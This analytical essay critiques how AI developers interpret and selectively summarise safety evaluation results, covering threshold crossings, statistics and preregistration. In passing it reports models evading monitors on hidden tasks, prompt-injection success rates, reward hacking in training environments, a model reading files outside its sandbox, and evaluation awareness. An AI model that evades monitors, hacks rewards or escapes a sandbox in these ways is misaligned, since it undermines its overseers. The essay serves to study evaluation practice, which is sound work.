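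In the survey for Claude Opus 4.6, five of 16 people at first thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. That is 31% of the sample, with a 95% interval from 11% to 59%. Under the majority standard for Opus 4.5, this result would have been reassuring even before Anthropic reduced the count to zero.

The critic had other complaints about the Opus 4.5 card. The cybersecurity tests were mostly saturated, and Anthropic stated no threshold for them. The biology conclusion relied on a written trial in which the model came extremely close to the limit. The critic wanted Anthropic to use tasks that would take a person a week or two, lower the threshold for the survey, and publish the exact questions. The critic still agreed with all of Anthropic's conclusions about the thresholds, but did so based on evidence from outside the card, such as independent measurements of how long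 a task the model could complete, and on an assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a large jump from earlier models. A reader with only the card would have had to be much less sure of those conclusions.

In a February 2026 note on its policy, Anthropic (2026) similarly wrote that ruling out the research threshold with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work or oversight, although its policy required a case about misalignment risk only after a crossing. This was a sensible response to an inconclusive result, because it brought some of the benefit of declaring a crossing without requiring proof that one had occurred.

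The rewritten policy took effect two weeks later. The old policy had a threshold for fully automating entry-level research work. The July 2026 version sets a higher one: a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must double for reasons that plausibly include automation. A separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings covers part of the gap, and Anthropic accepts that it applies to Claude Mythos 5.1. Still, anyone who tracks only whether Anthropic's models have crossed "the research threshold" would be comparing results judged by different criteria.

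### Threshold crossings in the Mythos 5.1 card

The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains several crossings, and Anthropic did not treat them all alike.

| Evaluation | Result | Anthropic's reading | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87; threshold 0.80 | The model may be able to help make known weapons | Safeguards already in place for earlier models |
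| RNA sequence design | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | Necessary but insufficient evidence of danger | No higher designation, but the same expanded safeguards as Mythos 5 |
| Virus shell prediction | Better than a specialised protein model | Same | Same |
| Influence campaigns | 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, in the higher tier's range | Inconclusive | Work on mitigations and a more realistic test |
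| Automated AI research tasks | Not run, since recent models had passed the best human scores on many | No longer a significant part of the decision | Reliance on staff experience and measures of progress |

In the influence-campaign test, a version of the model with reduced safety training ran a simulated social media operation lasting several weeks. In one scenario the goal was to discourage people from voting, and in the other it was to inflame divisions between groups. The simulated platforms banned accounts and limited posting, which tested whether the model could adapt. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score at the hardest level.

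| Model | Voter suppression, out of 32 | Polarisation, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, its higher level for harmful manipulation. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build trust with people and change their beliefs over the long term. Anthropic called the result inconclusive for two reasons.

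The first objection was saturation, since the model scored at or near the test's maximum. But a ceiling can only hide how far a model is above a threshold, and can't raise its score past one. Saturation would be a good objection if the test were so easy that harmless models scored in the same range, but scores in the first scenario varied by 11 points across the four models.

The second reason is much better, because Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their new beliefs, and in this test Claude models played the targets. However, Anthropic knew before running the test that the targets would be simulated. If no score on the test could establish Tier 2, the test can only help rule Tier 2 out, and this score did not rule it out. With Opus 4, "not ruled out" had led to stronger safeguards in biology. Here Anthropic said it was continuing to improve its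 mitigations, and reported that the versions of the model with full safety training refused the tasks.

Anthropic used two tests built with the company Dyno Therapeutics to assess risks from novel biological weapons. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones. Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. On average, Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of this group at design and the 90th at prediction. One of its eight prediction attempts beat the best person, but the higher benchmark requires the model's mean to exceed the best human score, so that attempt didn't count as crossing it. Anthropic therefore avoided treating the best of eight scores as typical.

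Anthropic considers both tests early indicators of danger that prove little by themselves. It concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts mainly because expert testers found that it rarely had new ideas, glossed over practical obstacles and misjudged how much detail a protocol needed. However, the testers used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. It kept its conclusion because it had seen similar weaknesses in the final model, but reported modestly lower confidence. By contrast, the flaws in the manipulation test were enough to make its worrying result inconclusive.

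The same card updates the August argument about misalignment. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitoring model noticing, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. Anthropic had also switched to a stronger monitor. Against it, Mythos 5.1 went unnoticed 22% of the time with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview had gone unnoticed 15% of the time in both settings against the old monitor. Oversight had therefore become weaker with extended thinking off and slightly stronger with it on. Anthropic also had somewhat weaker evidence about the new model's alignment because staff had used it less.

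Anthropic judged that neither change significantly weakened its case, and it left the rating at "low" because no single update implied a significant increase in risk. The problem of many small shifts applies here to arguments instead of scores. Both changes pointed toward higher risk, and checking them one at a time cannot show whether they are significant together. A developer could instead ask whether it would give the same rating if it wrote the whole case from scratch with the new evidence.

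### Worrying results that led to action

Anthropic had raised the misalignment rating to "low" a month earlier, after the incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. It chose the higher rating as a matter of judgement, even though it believed its formal argument probably still supported a lower one.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra states that the model meets the Critical threshold because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI still released the model, with stronger protections against harmful actions and stricter isolation for its own development work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at this level and that only a small group of trusted testers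 would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its own two cybersecurity tiers. The model was getting closer to the higher tier, but Anthropic had not yet seen it develop new kinds of attack. The two companies define their tiers differently, so the labels are hard to compare and don't show which model is more dangerous. The companies' actions were more alike than their labels, since Anthropic also blocks many offensive uses of the general release and limits the less restricted version to vetted users.

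Developers fixed some regressions with specific changes. Opus 4 gave harmful answers slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, partly because it was better at biology. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. This lowered the overall rate of harmful answers from 1.57% to 1.24%, so biology had accounted for about a fifth of them. In June 2026 Anthropic addressed Claude Fable 5's regressions on self-harm tests largely by updating the system prompt.

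Repairs like these depend on somebody treating a small regression as real. The Opus 4 difference was half a percentage point, and a developer could easily have dismissed it. Looking at which answers had become worse was more useful than arguing about whether the total had moved. It led to a fix that Anthropic could test directly and that would have been worth having even if the overall regression had been due to chance.

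### Would a reassuring result have met the same doubts?

Developers have mostly explained threshold crossings in five ways. Each explanation is sometimes correct, but people look for explanations when they dislike a result. A useful check is to ask whether anyone would have raised the same objection if the same evaluation had given a reassuring result.

| Explanation | Example | Could the same fault make a result look too reassuring? |
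|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Removing duplicate data, Opus 4 | Yes, if a ceiling hides a further rise |
| Leaked answers | Computational biology, Sonnet 4.5 | No, leaks raise scores |
| Unreliable grading | DNA screening, Mythos 5.1 | Yes, a grader can reject valid work |
| Weak proxy | Influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 | Yes, real people might be easier to manipulate than simulated ones |
| Noise | Undisclosed use of leaked answers, Mythos 5.1 | Yes, a small sample can hide a real problem |

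Refusals and broken tools can make a capability score too low, so a developer that checks high scores for leaked answers should check low scores for these problems just as carefully. Anthropic does part of this by testing versions of the model without safeguards.

The explanation for the DNA-screening test passes this check. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on only one of ten pathogens, which was reassuring, but Anthropic still warned that the grader might reject valid designs. Anthropic also questioned a reassuring result on CoBench, an internal test in which a model has to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers once solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, but Anthropic suggested that this might be an artefact, since staff found the new model somewhat more useful for such work and it tended to investigate more briefly. Likewise, when Mythos 5.1 did a little worse than Opus 5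 in some versions of the virus-shell test, Anthropic examined both models' reasoning and decided that the new one was not less capable.

The staff survey for Opus 4.6 is flawed because Anthropic followed up only with the five people who had given the worrying answer. The saturation argument about manipulation is also weak, because the developer would probably have cited a low score on the same test in its card as evidence against the capability.

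Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, mainly casts doubt on reassuring results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined how Anthropic handled it in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to look for signs that it regarded a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of the behavioural audit's transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. It's hard to believe that Anthropic would have omitted such an estimate if a similar share of the transcripts behind a worrying score had shown a fault in the test.

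Checking only the results that cross a threshold can make the total less accurate, even when every correction is right. Suppose a developer runs 100 evaluations, the model is truly above the threshold on 50 of them, and the tests are wrong 10% of the time in each direction. The developer will see 45 real crossings and five spurious ones, which add up to the correct total of 50. Staff then examine every crossing and remove the five spurious ones, but nobody examines the results below the threshold, which include five real crossings that the tests missed. The developer therefore reports 45 crossings when the true number is 50.

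To scrutinize results more evenly, a developer could write down a test's known weaknesses before running it, along with what each would imply for a high score and for a low one. It could also have staff run the same checks on a random sample of the results that raised no alarm as on those that did. Where possible, the people who look for faults in the software or the grading should not know which side of the threshold the result fell on. Transcripts often make the outcome obvious, but somebody can usually check whether a grader works without seeing the final score.

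### The case for leaving it to judgement

Developers have good arguments against binding themselves to a formula. Tests go out of date quickly, and a rule that names them can force a company to keep using a bad one. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy because it believed the new ones were a stronger assessment, even though one reading of the policy required an amendment first. Since then, models have passed the best human scores on many of the research tasks that later cards relied on. A company that had promised in 2024 to act on particular scores would now be acting on tests that no longer measure anything it cares about.

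Crossing a threshold also matters less when the safeguards it requires are already in place. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one virology task against a threshold of 0.80, but a score of 0.79 would have led to the same protections. Anthropic accepts that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold in such cases, which is a reasonable use of staff.

Judgement has sometimes favoured restrictions. It led to stronger safeguards for Opus 4 before anyone had shown that the model needed them, and to wider biology restrictions on Mythos 5 and 5.1 although Anthropic placed neither at the higher level. Outside testing has also supported some of the conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before release and found an above-trend result on a task that involved speeding up a small model's training. METR suspected that Mythos 5.1's training might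 have targeted similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on the tests that needed the most judgement, and METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

The main argument against relying on judgement is that outsiders can't tell what would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's risk assessments ultimately "a function of vibes", while accepting that they usually lead to good decisions. For example, in the biology results for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no team's plan had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the higher biology threshold, but wanted to know how high a number would have put it above.

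Mowshowitz did dispute the decision on automated research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because Anthropic counts progress in overall AI capabilities, which doesn't necessarily double when researchers' productivity does. But METR's estimate does not rule out a factor of 2. If danger were the null hypothesis, as it was for biology in 2025, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as possibly crossed.

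A company can publish a trigger and still leave the final decision to people. Anthropic has done something like this for CoBench, where it expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85%. Because the figure is public, outsiders will know when a model reaches it, and Anthropic will have to explain any decision to disregard the result.

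## Which results reach the summary

A published trigger, like the 85% on CoBench, helps outsiders only if the developer also publishes the score. Developers decide what to publish after seeing the results, and many readers read only the summary. Selective emphasis means giving some results more prominence after seeing them, and a developer can do it without writing anything false.

A developer can run a test and never report it, or report the result on page 85 of a card and leave it out of the summary. It can also mention the result in the summary but word it so that it sounds small.

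The executive summary of the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one clause on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page. In it, Anthropic calls the model its most robust to date on one external benchmark. Single attacks on that benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Claude Opus 5. The body of the card has four more tests. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded with extended thinking on and without the safeguards specific to prompt injection.

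| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2.50% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 6.04% | 2.09% | 0.28% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust than Fable 5.1 on three of the four. Anthropic has a good explanation for the coding results. A safety classifier passed most of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, and no attack succeeded on the requests Fable 5.1 answered itself. The extra safeguards also lower most of these attack success rates. But customers also get the older model when the classifier triggers. Readers couldn't tell any of this from the summary.

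Anthropic also describes a training problem more mildly towards the front of the card. In the body, it reports that around half of its computer-use training environments rewarded hacking or made it possible. The key findings of the alignment chapter mention only that "some" environments rewarded guessing login details, which is accurate but much narrower. The executive summary doesn't mention the problem.

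Softening phrases are harder to judge because they are often correct. The executive summary calls cases of the model working around restrictions "rare", at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Out of 10 million completions, that could still be almost 1,000 cases.

### Five notable results, out of how many?

Suppose a summary describes five threshold crossings, each of which a harmless model would produce 5% of the time. Whether they are worrying depends on how many tests the developer ran. If the tests are independent:

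| Tests run | Crossings expected by chance | Chance of five or more if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | About 1 in 3 million |
| 20 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 100 | 5 | 56% |

A summary could report the same five crossings whether the suite ran five tests or 100. Five in five would be overwhelming evidence of a problem, but a harmless model should produce five in 100 on average.

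If a developer reports only some of the tests that crossed their thresholds, readers need to know how many crossed as well as how many were run. Suppose it ran 100 tests, 15 crossed, and the summary describes the five most interesting. A reader who knows about the 100 tests but not the other ten crossings will attribute the five to chance. But a harmless model would produce 15 or more crossings only about once in 7,000 releases.

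Selective reporting can also exaggerate danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind as complaining that most papers on scheming (models covertly pursuing their own goals) "interpret cherry-picked results". One striking transcript is enough to prove that a model can behave in a certain way, but readers can't tell from it how often the model does so unless the researchers also report how many scenarios they tried.

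### The observation left out of the Fable 5.1 card

Readers know about one omission from the Fable 5.1 card because Anthropic asked an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, to review a near-final draft of the alignment chapter. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal Slack channels, which held the vast majority of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and let it direct other AI agents to help. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything material or excluded important concerns, and requested a short opinion for publication. The opinion should not reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or include claims the company could not substantiate.

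Mythos 5 called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary". The figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data, including a comparison that staff had corrected after finding a bug. Its reservations concerned "selection rather than accuracy", and Anthropic published them with a reply to each:

| What Mythos 5 found missing | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|
| Two observations that staff had grouped with a reported sandbox incident, and that the card covers only in aggregate | Describing them requires approval from outside partners, and they are less concerning than the reported incident |
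| Some known blind spots of the behavioural audit, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours | These behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well |
| One "borderline, within-noise audit observation" about sensitive content, which product safeguards have since addressed | The observation was within noise |

The last reply is defensible. The audit yields 180 comparisons with three earlier models alone, and most of the differences will be within noise. A developer that discussed each one would bury the results that matter. Singling out a difference within noise would also be selective emphasis, because it would present something that may well be due to chance as a finding.

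Small changes can add up over several releases. Suppose five successive models make 40, 48, 56, 64 and 72 false completion claims in 400 trials each. Each step raises the rate by two percentage points, with a p-value between 0.37 and 0.45, so a developer could leave each one out of the summary as noise. Between the first model and the fifth, the rate rises from 10% to 18%, with a p-value of 0.001. If someone checked all 60 metrics for such a drift, this result would narrowly miss the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0008, but it would still be a good reason to rerun the test. People outside the company can find the drift only if the earlier scores are public.

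Anthropic also didn't consistently apply the rule of leaving out results within noise. The executive summary of the same card mentions that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on factual questions, "within error bars". Somebody therefore judged that this result deserved a mention and the omitted one didn't. That judgement may have been right, but neither the review nor the reply names the omitted metric or gives the size of the result, so readers can't tell whether it appears in one of the card's charts.

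Putting every score in a table and discussing only the important ones would meet both concerns. The table gives no result special prominence and keeps the smaller results available for later comparison.

The review is useful but limited evidence. It covered only the alignment chapter, and Mythos 5 compared the draft with what staff had written to one another, so it couldn't detect problems nobody had noticed or tests nobody had discussed. Mythos 5 is also another of the company's own models, and it wrote the review under the company's instructions. It had already scored the audit's transcripts, so it would probably miss errors that came from its own judgement. A review by an outsider with the same access would be more convincing, although this one did find omissions that the staff who wrote the chapter had accepted.

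### Scores that change meaning between releases

Adding up small changes also requires the test to stay the same. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker from the prompt-injection table as its main coding benchmark. Switching attackers raises Fable 5.1's rate from 9% to 57% and reverses the order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Because Anthropic ran both attackers against all four models, readers can still connect the old series to the new one. That is harder for results from earlier cards, in which Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" had mistakenly used thinking.

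Developers change how they run capability benchmarks just as often. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* (Arnav, 2026) traces how they ran SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing. Anthropic used 489 of the 500 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then all 500 with a different set of tools for Claude 4. Anthropic averaged five trials for Claude Opus 4.5, then 25 with reasoning switched on for Opus 4.6. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks. Arnav describes the weeks before a launch as chaotic enough to explain many of these changes, and doesn't allege manipulation.

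The choice of question format can hide a gain in a dangerous capability. OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology troubleshooting with questions that had a single correct choice, and reported 59%, the same as the earlier o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that the test's makers recommend a harder version, which requires the model to identify every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

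Omitting a caveat can change what a score means. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, notes that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it described its LAB-Bench evaluation as saturated and no longer considered it a valid way to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported that the models were below the threshold but did not repeat the warning.

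A model can change while its name stays the same. Google, for example, offers a model name that always points to the latest stable version. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine AI providers publish quantitative safety metrics and six compare versions, but no public mechanism ties those results to the model a customer is using.

### What the published reports leave out

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts. Under the standard, developers should report how many questions and runs they used, how uncertain the scores are, which safeguards were active, and what results would rule a capability in or out. They should also report notable disagreements over the results and how much time staff had to interpret them before release. A report on poor tests can still score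 well, because the standard covers only how clearly the developer describes them.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, used it to grade three reports from spring 2025. Two of them usually graded each test independently, and all three settled disagreements. They then asked the companies to comment on the results. For its best-documented test, the Claude Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the industry average was probably worse.

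All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. The most important one requires the developer to write down in advance what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. A developer that hasn't done this can interpret almost any set of scores as showing that a model is safe enough.

Stein-Perlman makes a similar complaint about the same generation of models. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and was close to saturating the fourth. OpenAI still concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully, and didn't explain what scores would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better on one set of network-attack tests than its predecessor, which had already passed two of the three. Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking some examples of poor testing, so they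 can't show how common the problem is. The complaint about missing explanations is stronger because it covers the biology and cybersecurity conclusions of all three companies.

### A table of every test

The simplest remedy is an appendix that lists every test with its model snapshot, number of trials, score, uncertainty and threshold, along with earlier models' scores under the same method. The 60 audit metrics for four models would produce 240 scores, which would fit on a few pages. Readers could then apply whichever correction suits their question.

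Some details, such as questions about making weapons, are too dangerous to publish. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a group of government AI safety bodies, recommends giving sensitive material only to trusted recipients and publishing a general description. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body should see the withheld details and publish a statement about them. A developer can withhold these details and still publish the number of tests it ran.

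Readers can't tell from a results table whether the developer left tests out. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues criticise recent system cards for giving very little information about whether developers also ran benchmarks they didn't report. If developers listed their benchmarks before testing, readers could see which results were missing.

### Writing the plan before the results

Preregistration means filing a time-stamped plan before collecting data. PREP-Eval divides an evaluation into six phases and places preregistration at the end of the third, after the evaluators have chosen their tests and specified the analysis. They can still depart from the plan, but must explain every change in the final report. The plan can stay private or go only to a trusted outside body, which matters for tests of weapons capabilities.

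The plan for an evaluation suite should name the family of comparisons, the rule for flagging a result and the action that will follow. PREP-Eval leaves decisions such as whether to deploy until after the analysis, which is too late to stop a developer from adjusting the rule to suit the action it prefers. The plan could also name the results that the summary will report regardless of outcome. The summary could still include unexpected findings, labelled as such.

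Vaccaro proposes a similar template for experiments on AI agents and answers several objections. One is that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it necessary. Another is that researchers could explore first and register only the version that worked, so the template includes a question about how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Researchers could still lie, but a written record makes lying riskier.

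Vaccaro summarises early evidence from the social sciences that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, which is encouraging if the concern is false discoveries. To guard against missing real problems as well, a plan for safety tests has to specify the criteria a low score must meet before the developer can treat it as reassuring.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) is the most direct test of preregistration with language models. Researchers who use a model to classify data can adjust the prompt until the model gives the answer they want. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register the whole procedure and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, because nobody can have tuned the procedure for that model.

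The experiment covered 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 scientific reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of days and judged which day's food had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

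| | Review task | Food task |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Hacks that worked again | 26% | 27% |
| Share of all valid results that reached the bar | 12% | 24% |

In the last row, counted from the published results, a configuration that had worked on one model in the food task was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next, so selecting it gained the researcher almost nothing. Many of the repeated hacks on that task are probably due to chance, because a fair coin would land heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. On the review task, a configuration that had worked on one model was about twice as likely as any other to work on the next.

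Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice, registering their experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the next eligible model appeared. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, six failed on the new one. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%. In a separate simulation on the food task, running the analysis on the next model detected real effects about as often as rerunning it on the same model.

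An AI developer could do something similar by fixing its prompts, graders and thresholds on early snapshots of a model, before the final version exists. The protection would probably be weaker, because snapshots of one model resemble each other more than models from different companies do. Results from fixed prompts could also understate what the final model can do, so staff should still be free to try harder to draw out dangerous capabilities, as long as they report those attempts separately.

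OpenAI has published preregistered forecasts of a model's behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. They used these replies to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after GPT-5.4's release. They fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had changed their software after the release.

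One registered hypothesis was that the forecasting method would beat a baseline that assumed no change from the previous model. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). A second hypothesis was that the method would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts. Its p-value was 0.047, which would not be significant after correcting for two tests. The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

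In their abstract, Williams and colleagues mention only the comparison that worked. Preregistering the failed hypothesis led them to report it, with its p-value, in the body of the paper. Without preregistration, they could easily have reported only the successful comparison.

### Outside evaluators

External evaluators have less reason than a developer to protect a model's release. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught several recent incidents. In one, Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The partner running the test then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. It could find the earlier case only because it had kept results that didn't seem important at the time.

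An outside evaluator's findings reach the public only if someone is free to publish them. The two observations that Anthropic could not describe came from external partners, whose approval it needed. Readers also need to know the evaluators' conflicts of interest and level of access to the model, but *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit both.

Arnav wants nonprofit auditors to run the published benchmarks by a standard method and to commit in advance to releasing the results at launch. Several funders would share the cost, and AI companies would hold no seats on the auditors' boards. The proposal is based on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Euro NCAP changes its tests occasionally, but marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

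This would prevent a developer from hiding a bad score on a test it had requested. But under Arnav's proposal the developer still chooses the tests, so it could leave out the ones it expects to go badly. The auditor should be able to add its own tests. It should also publish its full list of tests, because if it reported only alarming results, readers still wouldn't know how many tests had been run.
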